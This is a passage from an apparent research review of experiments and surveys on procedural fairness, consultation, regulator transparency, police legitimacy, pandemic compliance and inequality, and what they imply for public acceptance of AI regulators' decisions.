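The decisions also differed in kind, since losing a vote about school rules usually isn't personal in the way that being turned down for a job by a careless manager is. The psychologists Kwok Leung, Kwok-Kit Tong and Allan Lind have suggested that procedure matters less when people react together to something like a tax rise than when a planning office or the police deal with them individually. An AI oversight body would make both kinds of decision. The laboratory findings about explanations and respect probably apply when an automated age check locks someone out. The Swedish experiments are the better guide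 to decisions that affect everybody at once, such as blocking a release.

The two literatures therefore contradict each other less than they first appear to. They disagree about whether fair procedures help losers more than winners, but many of the older experiments also found that outcomes mattered far more than procedures. The researchers treated this finding as a check that the experiment had worked and said little about it.

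Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found results similar to the Swedish ones in survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, in which experts made a decision with or without giving the public a say. When the issue was important to people, whether the public had a say made no difference to their reactions. This is discouraging for AI regulators, whose hardest decisions will probably be about things people care about. However, Earle and Siegrist asked about broad goals such as strengthening laws and treaties, and measured support for the decision-makers' efforts rather than acceptance of a specific ruling.

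### Comparing losers with losers

I think regulators need to compare procedures with each other, rather than compare the effect of procedure with the effect of outcome. A regulator can't give everyone the outcome they want, and it shouldn't choose its safety decisions by popularity, so it needs to know whether the losers accept a decision more under one procedure than under another. By that standard, a gain of 0.6 points is modest but worthwhile. However, most of the procedures in the Swedish experiments raised acceptance by much less than that.

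A better reason not to give up on procedure is that, as Esaiasson and colleagues accept, fair arrangements may build long-term trust in an authority even if they don't win acceptance for a particular policy. In Easton's terms, procedure might add to diffuse support while doing little for specific support. An experiment with one decision and one questionnaire can't detect such a long-term effect.

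*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied only people on the losing side of a decision. The participants were 181 online crowd-workers, and the decisions concerned contested workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should put domestic workers first. An AI interviewer held 45-minute spoken interviews about people's lives and views. A second program then placed the interviewees on a map by how strongly it predicted they would support each proposal. Participants who used the map opened three profiles with different views, listened to clips of those people describing their experiences, and guessed how they would vote. Every participant then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences.

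People who used the map thought the decisions were more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood others better. The map did not consistently make them more curious about the other participants or more willing to engage with them, and sometimes it drew attention to how divided they were.

This is encouraging, since nobody in the experiment had won. But the study was small, with only about 45 people in each of its four groups if the split was even, and the decisions had no effect on anyone's wages. The map also combined recorded voices, predictions and prompts to reflect, so we can't easily tell which of them helped. And because everyone lost, we can't compare the map's effect with that of winning. For an AI regulator, the result suggests that hearing from fellow citizens who wanted a restriction might help people who didn't. This might not work when the people who benefit are company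 owners, because hearing a billionaire's life story may not have the same effect as hearing a cleaner's.

### Whom a regulator consults

Agencies often consult outsiders before they make a rule, partly in the hope that people will then accept it. *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making* (Beyers and Arras, 2020) tested whether this works in Belgium, with 2,138 citizens and 228 leaders of companies in food, packaging, retail and hospitality. Each person read one of five versions of an invented newspaper article. In every version, the European Environment Agency wanted to require organic packaging instead of conventional plastic for all food. This would help the environment but cost the industry money and probably raise prices. The proposal is a fair parallel to an AI safety rule that burdens developers directly and users indirectly.

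The versions differed only in whom the agency had consulted. The table gives the average acceptance of the procedure, from 0 to 1.

| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who wished to take part, online | 0.44 | 0.39 |

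Consulting business alone did not improve citizens' view of the agency. Citizens liked the mixed committee best, and Beyers and Arras had not expected them to prefer it to an open consultation. The mixed committee also had the highest average rating among company leaders, but the differences from the open consultation and the business committee were not statistically significant. Only 4.4% of the companies they approached took part, so the company results are much less reliable than the citizen results.

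The "nobody" version may make consultation look better than it is, because it told readers outright that neither business nor consumer groups had been involved. Real agencies seldom announce that they consulted no one. In a pilot, the article didn't mention consultation, and many readers complained that they couldn't judge the procedure.

None of this had a significant effect on acceptance of the packaging rule itself, which averaged about 0.71 among citizens and 0.61 among company leaders. (One published figure, a drop of 0.09 among citizens after consultation with business only, doesn't fit the rest of the analysis and is probably a misprint.) The rule was already fairly popular, so consultation had limited room to raise acceptance. Belgians are also used to governments that negotiate with organised interests, and people elsewhere might respond less favourably to a committee.

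Beyers and Arras are more hopeful about people who tend to oppose regulation, whom they identified by asking respondents where they stood between left and right. Among citizens with a low opinion of the procedure, predicted acceptance of the rule fell from 0.72 on the far left to 0.36 on the far right, but among those with a high opinion of it, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.80. Beyers and Arras take this as a sign that a good procedure can reconcile people to rules they would normally dislike, though company leaders showed no such pattern.

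That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers randomly assigned the consultation, not people's opinion of it, and a right-wing reader who dislikes plastic may approve of both the rule and the procedure. We can check this roughly using the correlation across all citizens, where moving from the lowest to the highest opinion of the procedure was associated with a rise of about 0.5 in acceptance of the rule. If that relationship were causal, the mixed committee, which improved opinion of the procedure by 0.17, should have raised acceptance by nearly 0.09. The actual difference was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02. Path C, in which the outcome affects perceived fairness, seems to explain much of the correlation better. To settle the question for right-leaning people, researchers would have to compare that group's acceptance of the rule across the five articles.

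Thomas Bernauer and colleagues had earlier run similar experiments on climate policy, one in India and the United States and another in China. According to Beyers and Arras, both found that consulting business and civil society groups together improved people's view of the process. In China, people viewed the process more negatively if only business took part. Neither experiment measured whether people accepted the resulting decision or would tolerate a costly one.

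An AI agency that takes advice only from AI companies can therefore expect no credit for consulting them, and may be blamed for it. Adding users, workers and independent researchers to its advisory committee should improve the agency's reputation for fairness, but the Belgian results give little reason to think that this would win support for an unpopular restriction.

### Reasons, penalties and mistakes

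Regulators can also publish their reasoning. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested whether this increases trust, using 1,546 Dutch adults and three real regulators, for financial markets, education and health care. A control group read only a general description of the regulator. The others read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and later sanctioned it. Some also learned how the regulator had reached the decision, why, or both.

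Reading about the decision raised trust in the education and health care inspectorates but had no significant effect for the financial regulator. Overall, it explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. Giving reasons worked no better than other kinds of openness, except in education, where readers found the decision harder and were less inclined to agree with the sanction. If that holds elsewhere, an AI agency should take most care over its reasons when a case is controversial. The experiment can't separate the effect of openness from that of enforcement, because everyone who read about the decision also learned that the regulator had eventually punished an offender, and that alone may have pleased them. The three regulators paid for the data collection and employed three of the six authors, but the lack of a significant effect for the financial regulator suggests that the authors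 weren't hiding bad news.

A larger experiment varied how tough the regulator was. In *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024) surveyed 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. Participants read about a vegetable grower that had used too much pesticide, a bank that had failed to stop money laundering and a hospital that had lost patients' data to hackers. The regulator interpreted the rules strictly or flexibly, issued a large fine or a warning, and either let the offender explain itself first or did not.

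Strictness raised trust by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale and a large fine raised it by 0.14, but neither effect was consistent across countries. For comparison, average trust was 0.88 points higher in the Netherlands than in Israel. Simply learning that the regulator had acted made no significant difference overall, which is hard to reconcile with the Dutch experiment. Perhaps the Dutch readers liked the longer story, in which the regulator was patient at first and firm later.

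Hearing the offender's side didn't lower trust in the regulator in the combined results, and in finance it slightly raised trust. The researchers had expected such a hearing to make the regulator look captured. An AI agency can probably give developers a proper hearing before penalising them without losing trust, at least if the public knows that it is also willing to impose the penalty. Heavy fines are unlikely to transform its reputation.

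In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) tested different ways for a regulator to respond to its own failures. They gave 1,568 Danes news reports of regulatory failures, such as poisonings from broccoli with too much pesticide on it. Depending on the version, the agency declined to comment, said it had kept to acceptable standards, blamed a lack of resources, apologised, or accepted responsibility and assigned more staff. In a control version, nobody asked the agency for a comment.

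When the agency had been too lax, the two responses that accepted responsibility did better than silence in all three sectors. After a leak of hospital data, for example, average trust was 3.68 out of 7 when the agency accepted responsibility and 3.21 when it refused to comment. The best individual responses were usually promising more staff and, more surprisingly, claiming to have kept to acceptable standards. Aleksovska and colleagues conclude that silence is the least effective strategy. This somewhat overstates their results, because silence was significantly worse than only some of the other responses, and only when the agency had been too lax.

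They also tested a case in which the financial regulator had been too strict. Nothing the regulator said changed trust significantly, and trust in the control group was about the same as when the regulator had been too lax (3.41 and 3.38). The AI equivalent would be a regulator that holds back a model for months and then finds it was harmless. On this evidence, neither an apology nor a good excuse would help much. However, the evidence comes from one sector in one high-trust country.

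These last three experiments mainly measured trust in the regulator, not acceptance of a particular ruling. Only the Dutch experiment also measured agreement with the decisions, and its participants generally preferred the sanction to the second chance.

### Who profits from the industry

None of these experiments varied who gains from the regulated industry as a whole. The Belgian article described the costs of the packaging rule the same way to everyone and didn't mention who owned the food companies. In the Swedish classes, the money went either to the students or to charity, never to just a few students.

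People may want tougher treatment for organisations that exist to make a profit. In the six-country experiment, a large fine raised trust by 0.17 points when the offender was a vegetable grower or a bank, but by only 0.07 when it was a hospital. In the Dutch experiment, people were keener to punish a lender than a school, and the researchers suggest that the public has less patience with private markets than with public services. But a school and a lender differ in many other ways, including whether a fine would hurt children.

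The Swedish framework helps show how concentrated gains from AI could affect whether people accept a regulator's decisions. Outcome favourability depends on whether people get the decision they want, regardless of their reasons. Esaiasson and colleagues therefore count someone who opposes a congestion tax because it is hard on the poor as a loser if the tax passes, just like someone who wants to drive for free. By the same logic, someone who wants an AI model blocked because its owners are already too rich counts as a winner when the regulator blocks it. If resentment of AI fortunes changes what people want a regulator to do, it affects acceptance through the outcome, which had the strongest effects in these experiments, and better hearings would do little to offset it. If resentment mainly makes people distrust the regulator, the job experiment suggests that fair procedures would do much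 less to soften a bad outcome.

A small change to the Belgian design, telling readers whether few or many people profit from the industry, would test part of this. If only the readers told that few people profit rated a business-only committee worse than no consultation, concentrated gains would have turned an unhelpful procedure into a harmful one. None of the studies of governments and regulators described here tested this. There has also been a seven-country experiment on AI regulation itself, but it belongs with the AI polls.

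## Studies of whether people comply with police, tax and pandemic rules

Most experiments on fair procedures measure what people say about a decision, but regulators also need people to comply, especially when a rule is as easy to evade as an age check. For decades, researchers have studied why people follow rules that are hard to enforce, mainly among drivers, taxpayers and, more recently, people living under pandemic restrictions. They have found that fair treatment sometimes improves people's opinion of an authority, but the evidence that it changes behaviour is much weaker.

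### Tyler and Levi on why people obey

Tom Tyler gave the most influential account of why people comply with rules in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. He doubted that fear of punishment could explain why people obey everyday laws, because the chance of getting caught is usually low. He argued that when officials treat people fairly, people come to see those officials as legitimate and then feel obliged to obey them even when no one is checking. Tyler later divided fair treatment into the quality of decisions and the quality of personal treatment (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*).

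Tyler's main evidence came from telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked how often they broke six ordinary laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking these laws less often, even after he allowed for their fear of getting caught and their own moral views. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts between the interviews, people who reported fair treatment tended to have a better opinion of those institutions afterwards.

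Interviewing people twice helps establish what came first. But Tyler couldn't randomly assign people to respectful or rude police officers, and he had to rely on their own reports of how often they littered.

The political scientist Margaret Levi paid more attention to what other citizens are doing. Writing about taxation and military conscription, she argued that people give "contingent consent", meaning that they go along with a burdensome demand if they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and believe that others are doing their share. Levi called paying tax "quasi-voluntary", since most people choose to pay but know that the state can punish those who don't. On this view, enforcement also reassures willing taxpayers that others aren't taking advantage of them.

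Levi's idea is more relevant than Tyler's when the gains go to a few, because it concerns whether other people, including a company's shareholders, are sharing the burden.

In trials with more than 200,000 British taxpayers, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues found that payment reminders worked better when they mentioned that most people paid on time. In an earlier experiment in Minnesota, Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod found little or no effect from letters that appealed to taxpayers' sense of duty or told them that most people were honest. The British taxpayers already owed a known sum, while the Minnesotans were deciding how much income to declare. Telling people what others do may work better when the authority can already see who hasn't complied.

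### Three police trials

*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reported the first randomised field trial of procedural fairness in routine police encounters. Police in Queensland, Australia, can stop drivers at random for a breath test, which normally took 20 or 30 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside operations to the usual procedure or to a script. Officers with the script greeted drivers, explained the test and invited questions. They also told drivers how many people had died on the roads (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*). They ended by handing over a newsletter and thanking the driver for something, such as wearing a seat belt.

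Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drink-driving had changed. Their satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their reported compliance during the stop was 0.07 standard deviations higher. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. With an effect of 0.07, if one driver were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the script would report more compliance about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and it couldn't show whether anyone later drove drunk less often.

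MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat this success in Scotland and failed. They matched all 20 of Scotland's road policing units in pairs during a Christmas safety campaign and randomly chose one unit from each pair to use a checklist of key messages and hand out a leaflet. Drivers' trust in the officers and satisfaction with the stop rose in the comparison areas but not in the areas with the new messages, so the intervention seems to have left both slightly lower than they would otherwise have been. The evidence for harm is weak, because the differences were significant only at the 10% level and only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires came back. General trust in the police and belief in their legitimacy didn't change significantly.

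Normal police stops were very different in the two places. Queensland's were abrupt, so almost any courtesy was an improvement. Scottish police can't demand a breath test without reasonable suspicion. Their stops took longer, and many officers already explained themselves and tried to put worried drivers at ease. On each question about the stop, at least 80% of the Scottish drivers answered positively, which left little room for improvement. The checklist may also have made a natural conversation feel scripted, though the researchers couldn't test that.

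An AI agency that explains its decisions as little as Anthropic says the Commerce Department did in June 2026 has a lot to gain from explaining more. An agency that already explains its decisions well would probably gain little by adding a paragraph about how much it values the public.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports the most demanding trial, which took place in the United States. For nine months, 28 officers patrolled 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half of the officers, chosen at random, took a five-day course in fair treatment, and the others had half a day on patrol tactics and data collection. Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode with them on 129 shifts, and interviewers questioned residents before and after the trial.

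The table follows the chain from the officers' behaviour to crime. Except in the last row, effects are in standard deviations.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the training |
|---|---|
| Fairness of officers, as observers scored it | 0.39 |
| Disrespect by officers, as observers scored it | −0.51 |
| Residents' belief that police harass people on their street | −0.47 |
| Residents' belief that police use too much force | −0.34 |
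| Residents' view of how fair the police are | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Police legitimacy on the resident's own street | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Police legitimacy across the city | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Recorded crime | 14% lower |

The course clearly changed how officers behaved, and those who took it made over 60% fewer arrests than the other officers. Residents noticed less harassment and violence but didn't come to see the police as more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their findings don't support Tyler's model as a whole.

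The trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or more, so it could have missed a small gain in legitimacy. Officers who had taken the course did only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets, and untrained colleagues handled many of the emergency calls. Some residents had probably never spoken to a trained officer.

The fall in crime is also hard to interpret. Police recorded less crime during the trial, but the drop in calls from the public was smaller and not statistically significant. Fewer arrests could have led to fewer recorded crimes, although the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway. If crime did fall, a stronger belief in police legitimacy is an unlikely cause, because the researchers found no increase in that belief. The cause may have been fewer hostile encounters with the police.

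### The dispute over causation

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep had already questioned Tyler's model in reviews published in 2017 and 2020. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to think the police are legitimate, and that people who think this tend to obey the law, but they denied that researchers had shown a causal connection. Law-abiding people give the police fewer reasons to be rude. Someone who already dislikes the police may take offence at a stop that another driver finds polite. A neighbourhood's history could also produce both distrust and crime. If explanations like these account for the correlations, training officers to be fairer won't make people more law-abiding.

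A US National Academies committee chaired by Weisburd similarly found in 2018 that there were too few rigorous studies to say whether fair policing improves attitudes or reduces crime. MacQueen and Bradford, who are sympathetic to Tyler's theory, also conceded that researchers had shown correlation much more convincingly than cause. Telep later helped run the American trial, whose results partly justify the criticism.

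Tyler defended the approach in a 2017 review, *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?*, and some experiments support it. Kyle Peyton, Michael Sierra-Arévalo and David Rand had police officers make short, friendly visits to randomly chosen homes in New Haven, Connecticut. The visits improved people's view of police legitimacy, and the effect was still measurable three weeks later. Contact with the police can therefore change attitudes. But the experiment compared a friendly visit with no visit, so it didn't test whether people respond differently to fair and unfair decisions. It also didn't measure lawbreaking.

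As evidence that fair treatment changes behaviour, supporters often cite Raymond Paternoster and colleagues' study of men arrested for domestic violence in Milwaukee. Men who felt the police had treated them fairly were less likely to be violent again. The study used records of later violence, which are better evidence than the men's own reports. But the police didn't randomly choose whom to treat fairly, so Nagin and Telep's objection still applies.

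Meta-analyses have not settled whether fair treatment by the police leads people to see them as legitimate. Chan and colleagues combined 123 studies with 200,966 participants and found that people who thought the police were fair also tended to think them legitimate. The link was stronger among younger people and in more developed countries. Identity accounted for part of the link, because people who thought the police were fair also identified more with the police or with the community they represent. But most of this evidence is correlational, so combining more of it makes the estimate of the correlation more precise without showing how much fair treatment affects legitimacy. Some studies also measure legitimacy as general trust and confidence in the police, so their questions about fairness and legitimacy may overlap, which would inflate the link.

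*Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) is a better guide to cause and effect. It reviewed 30 studies in which police deliberately tried to be fairer. Public satisfaction and confidence improved, but better opinions of the police don't necessarily lead to better compliance. It seems reasonable to conclude that fair treatment can improve people's opinion of an authority, especially one that previously treated them badly, but that nobody has shown how much it increases compliance.

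### When people doubt the law itself

If the gains from AI go to a few, an honest regulator may have to enforce rules that many people see as part of an unfair system. Kristina Murphy, Tom Tyler and Amy Curtis studied a similar problem in *Nurturing Regulatory Compliance* (2009). They pointed out that earlier researchers had asked whether people saw the authority as legitimate, but not whether they saw its laws that way. Someone can respect the tax office and still think the tax code unfairly favors the rich.

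Murphy and colleagues used surveys on taxation, social security and policing. In all three, fair treatment was more strongly linked to compliance among people who questioned the law than among people who accepted it. They explained that people who doubt the law keep a social distance from the authorities, and respectful treatment may bring them closer. The finding is encouraging for an AI regulator because it suggests that good procedures may matter most to the people who are most sceptical of the system.

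Another possible explanation is that people who accept a law mostly obey it however officials treat them, so fair treatment has little room to make a difference. The practical advice would stay the same, since a regulator should put its effort where compliance is in doubt. Nagin and Telep raise a more serious objection, which is that breaking the rules may affect how fairly people feel they are treated. The surveys recorded people's own views of their treatment, and someone who cheats on their taxes may have had worse dealings with the tax office as a result.

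The finding seems to conflict with the job-application experiment by Brockner, Bianchi and colleagues, in which a fair procedure did almost nothing for rejected applicants who distrusted the manager. But those applicants distrusted the person making the decision, while Murphy and colleagues studied people who doubted the rules, and someone who doubts the tax rules can still respond well to an honest official.

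For AI, much depends on whom people resent. If they think the economy is unfair but the regulator is honest, Murphy and colleagues give some reason to expect good procedures to help. If they think the regulator works for the companies, the job experiment is probably the better guide. The comparison is also inexact, because doubting a law isn't quite the same as doubting the economic order around it. A person might think an AI testing law is sensible and still object to who owns the companies it applies to.

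### Lockdown rules and trust in government

The pandemic restrictions of 2020 are the closest example of safety rules that apply to everyone. They were burdensome and hard to enforce, and many people followed them mainly to protect someone else.

For *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines* (2021), Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt followed 51,600 British adults from April to June 2020. Each week, participants rated from 1 to 7 how closely they were following official recommendations. The researchers compared each person's answers with that person's own usual level. This removes stable differences between people, such as a cautious temperament, that could explain both trust and compliance.

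When people's confidence in the government rose, their compliance tended to be slightly higher at the next survey. No other attitude or experience that the researchers tested in this way predicted later compliance. Happier, less lonely and better-informed people complied more, but changes in their happiness, loneliness or knowledge didn't lead to changes in compliance. This illustrates Nagin and Telep's point, because a researcher who had surveyed these people only once might have recommended making them happier to increase compliance.

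The effect of confidence was small, and about a third of any change in compliance carried over to the next survey. At that rate, only about a ninth would remain after two surveys, so one reassuring speech would have little lasting effect. Wright and colleagues argue that even small changes can matter across a whole population, which is true of an infectious disease. Their participants had volunteered for a study about Covid, and about three-quarters were women, although the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. Something else that changed from week to week, such as the number of cases, could have affected both confidence and compliance.

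Other researchers are less sure that trust matters. One of the studies in *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* found no overall link between political trust and social distancing. For *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, Boehm, Boadu and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in England eight times between October 2020 and December 2021. The share who trusted the government to control the virus ranged from 28% to 44%, and the researchers thought it unclear whether higher trust would have increased compliance. Trust was lower both among people who thought the measures went too far and among those who thought they didn't go far enough. The second group was larger and, after adjustment for other factors, even less trusting. An AI regulator could similarly lose the trust of both people who want a model released and people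 who want it banned.

### The adviser who broke lockdown

On 27 March 2020, a few days after the British lockdown began, the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, drove with his family from London to Durham, in the north of England. Two weeks later they made a 60-mile round trip to Barnard Castle. Newspapers broke the story on 22 May, and the prime minister refused to dismiss Cummings. The episode was a natural test of what happens when people think that those in power are exempt from a safety rule.

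*Social norms, social identities and the COVID-19 pandemic* (Neville, Templeton and colleagues, 2021) cites a 19% drop over six weeks in trust in the government to give accurate information about the virus. Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, who also carried out the study of adherence, analysed over 220,000 survey responses for *The Lancet*. They found that confidence in the government clearly began to fall on the day the Cummings story came out, according to The Independent's *Could the ‘Cummings Effect’ hamper efforts to tackle a second coronavirus wave?*. Confidence also fell after the government announced that it would relax the lockdown, so the scandal wasn't the only cause of the decline that spring.

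Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, were already surveying about 1,000 people in ten British cities when the story broke, and questioned them again in early June. Of those who had heard the story, 84% thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68% said they were angry. People who thought bending the rules was acceptable complied less, and this attitude was strongly linked to the belief that people in power bend the rules too. But people who were angry with Cummings were more likely to keep their distance from others. Jackson and colleagues suggest that he may have become a useful example of how not to behave.

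Neville and colleagues explain this difference by group identity. People who saw Cummings as one of their own could take his trip as a sign that breaking the rules was normal, while those who saw him as an outsider could take pride in behaving better than he did. That is plausible, but compliance may also have caused the anger. Someone who missed a parent's funeral to obey the rules has more reason to be furious than someone who broke them to see friends. The survey can't separate these explanations, and Jackson and colleagues describe their data as provisional.

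The public could react in similar ways if a few people capture the gains from AI. Suppose a regulator withdraws an AI model for safety reasons, and the public then learns that the company's executives still use it at home. Some people would conclude that the rule was never serious and look for a way around it. Others would be outraged and want the rule enforced more strictly. Trust in the regulator could fall in both groups, even though compliance fell only in the first and rose in the second.

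### Whether the rule works and whether others follow it

People also judge a rule by what it achieves. Georgieva, Lantta and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Effectiveness, Restrictiveness, and Compliance with Containment Measures against the Covid-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 9,543 people in 11 countries about 44 measures. For social distancing, a 10% increase in how effective people thought the rule was went with a 5% increase in compliance, while a 10% reduction in how uncomfortable they found it went with only a 1% increase. A 10% increase in trust in the government went with a 4% increase. Fear of infection had the largest effect, at 10.5%.

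These figures are uncertain because Georgieva and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and Facebook advertisements, and measured everything by questionnaire. People who ignored a rule may have told themselves afterwards that it didn't work. Across countries, average compliance also did not simply rise with trust in government. Dutch respondents rated their government's honesty about the outbreak highest but reported the lowest compliance with distancing, at 53%. Polish respondents trusted their government least and reported 65% compliance.

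An Australian survey suggests that effectiveness also matters for trust. In *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply with Social Distancing*, people's view of how effective the government was predicted their trust in it much more strongly than their view of how fair the police were (standardised coefficients of 0.45 and 0.16). The two views are of different institutions, so this isn't a direct comparison of effectiveness and fairness. Still, an AI agency may be making a mistake if it concentrates on how it treats people and neglects to show that its rules prevent harm.

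Levi's second condition, that other people are doing their share, also seems to have mattered in the pandemic. In Jackson and colleagues' survey, people who thought their neighbours would disapprove of rule-breaking complied more. In *What drives compliance with COVID-19 measures over time?*, Six, de Vadder and colleagues (2021) studied possible motives for complying, including trust in government and seeing others respect the rules, in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They concluded that the basis for voluntary compliance became more fragile over the months, with different groups complying for different reasons.

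People tend to misjudge how well others comply. Neville and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of respondents rated their own compliance as better than the population average. *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* (Williams, Armitage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants in British focus groups usually blamed their own lapses on confusing rules and other people's on deliberate rule-breaking. If people comply only when others do, this bias could undermine a rule that almost everyone is following. An AI regulator could correct it by publishing compliance rates, if they are high. Announcing that thousands of teenagers have beaten an age check would probably encourage many others to try.

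### Rules for developers and rules for users

When a safety rule binds only AI developers, the public has nothing to obey, so studies of drivers and lockdowns can't show whether the rule will work. They do help to predict whether people will trust the body that made it. The trials give only modest grounds for hoping that better treatment will increase that trust. It improved opinions in Queensland, where the starting point was poor, but fairer behaviour by the American officers had no detectable effect on their legitimacy.

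Research on individuals is a poor guide to whether developers themselves will comply, because companies have lawyers, shareholders and large sums at stake. Some relevant evidence comes from Australian nursing homes, where John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But nursing homes aren't racing each other to build a more powerful product. Levi's idea may be more useful here, because a developer that delays a model for testing will want to know that its rivals are delaying theirs. With only a few leading developers, a regulator can check this much more easily than a government can check who is meeting whom indoors.

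Among restrictions on users, the pandemic studies apply best to identity checks and age limits, which people can evade as they could lockdown rules. However, two motives that supported lockdowns may be weaker for AI. Many people feared catching the virus, but few are likely to feel the same about an unverified chatbot account. People could also show others that they cared by keeping their distance, which they cannot do by uploading a passport alone at home. Jackson and Bradford (2021) argue in *Us and them* that following lockdown rules was a strong signal to one's own group.

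None of these studies tested whether compliance falls when a few people profit from the activity being restricted. The closest evidence comes from the 11-country survey and concerns people who lost a job or income in the pandemic. They made up 26% of respondents, and only about 18% of them had received any compensation. Those who received none reported the lowest compliance with 27 of the measures, but after Georgieva and colleagues allowed for other factors, compensation still made a significant difference for only seven.

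## Surveys on unequal gains, trust and the demand for regulation

Researchers can't change a country's income distribution to see what happens to trust, so they use surveys to compare countries with different levels of inequality, and people in the same country who disagree about whether the division of income is fair. People who see the division as unfair usually trust their institutions less, but they often want more regulation as well. Nearly all of this work is about incomes and national governments, so it applies only loosely to AI companies and the bodies that oversee them.

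### Measured inequality and perceived unfairness

*Income Inequality, Distributive Fairness and Political Trust in Latin America* (Zmerli and Castillo, 2015) used a 2011 survey in 18 countries on how fair people thought their country's income distribution was. People who thought it unfair trusted political institutions less, and trust was also lower in countries where measured inequality was higher. But the link between perceived unfairness and distrust was weaker in the most unequal countries. Perhaps people there have stopped expecting politicians to do anything about inequality, so trust is similarly low among those who resent it and those who don't. *Economic Inequality and Unfairness Evaluations of Income Distribution* (García Sánchez, García Castro and colleagues) later covered the same region over 23 years, with more than 250,000 participants, and again found that measured inequality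 and perceived unfairness both predicted lower trust.

Bobzien (2023), in *Income Inequality and Political Trust*, tried to separate how much inequality people see from how much they want. People in an international survey chose from five diagrams of societies with different degrees of inequality, picking the one most like their own country and the one they would prefer. Bobzien converted each diagram into a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has it all. Someone who placed their country at 42 and preferred a society at 20 had a "fairness gap" of 22 points. The average gap was about 10 points.

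That survey didn't ask about political trust, so Bobzien used trust data from a different European survey with 41,132 respondents. One version of the analysis gave each respondent the average gap for their country and year, and four others used the average for people there of the same sex, age group, education or employment status. The analysis controlled for income, education, age, sex, occupation, employment and national wealth. With the national averages, a five-point wider gap was associated with about 0.65 points less trust on a scale from 0 to 10. With the other groupings, the difference was between 0.25 and 0.6 points. By comparison, the richest tenth of households were about 0.36 points more trusting than the poorest tenth. Once the analysis included the gap, five more points of measured inequality were associated with only 0.15 to 0.4 points less trust, and this was statistically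 significant in just one of the five versions.

So perceived unfairness predicts distrust better than measured inequality does. The questions about income distribution and about politicians came from separate surveys of different people, so the link can't be explained by gloomy individuals complaining about both. But a whole country can be gloomy, and the national comparison has only 31 data points, each for one country in one year, however many individuals took part.

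Measured inequality may still matter, partly by shaping perceptions. Bobzien estimates that about half of its small effect on trust works through the fairness gap, though the article is inconsistent about whether the other half is statistically significant. Inequality could also harm trust even if people misjudge how unequal their country is. *Why economic inequality undermines political trust*, a study of China, argues that inequality makes government work worse, for example by making courts less fair and officials less responsive, and that people react to this.

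The stronger result for perceptions suggests that an AI regulator could lose trust because people believe a few firms take all the gains, even if the statistics show otherwise. Conversely, trust might hold up for a while if AI companies captured most of the gains but few people noticed.

### Which comes first

Norway and Sweden have low inequality and high trust, while Bulgaria has some of the lowest trust in Bobzien's data. But these countries differ in many other ways. A long history of honest government could have made Scandinavians both more equal and more trusting, in which case inequality itself might have little effect on trust. Trust might also reduce inequality, since people who trust the state may be more willing to pay the taxes that reduce it.

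Following the same countries over time helps with the first problem, because a country's history doesn't change from one survey to the next. Bienstman studied 28 European democracies over 16 years in *Does inequality erode political trust?* Both long-standing differences in inequality between countries and changes in inequality within them were linked to trust. In CORDIS's *Economic inequality increases political and social distrust*, the sociologist Markus Gangl, who coordinates a research project with a database of over five million records, calls the effect of inequality on trust "pretty immediate".

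Gangl's group also tracked changes within 22 European democracies between 2014 and 2018. They measured inequality by dividing the income of the richest fifth of households by that of the poorest fifth. When this ratio rose by one, as it did in Lithuania, average trust in parliament, parties and politicians fell by about 0.24 points out of 10. The researchers allowed for economic performance and, in a further check, for the arrival of asylum seekers in 2015, which might have affected both inequality and trust, but they can't rule out the effects of every other event in those years. Falling trust seems less likely to have caused the rise in inequality over such a short period, because people can lose trust quickly but a loss of trust takes longer to affect incomes.

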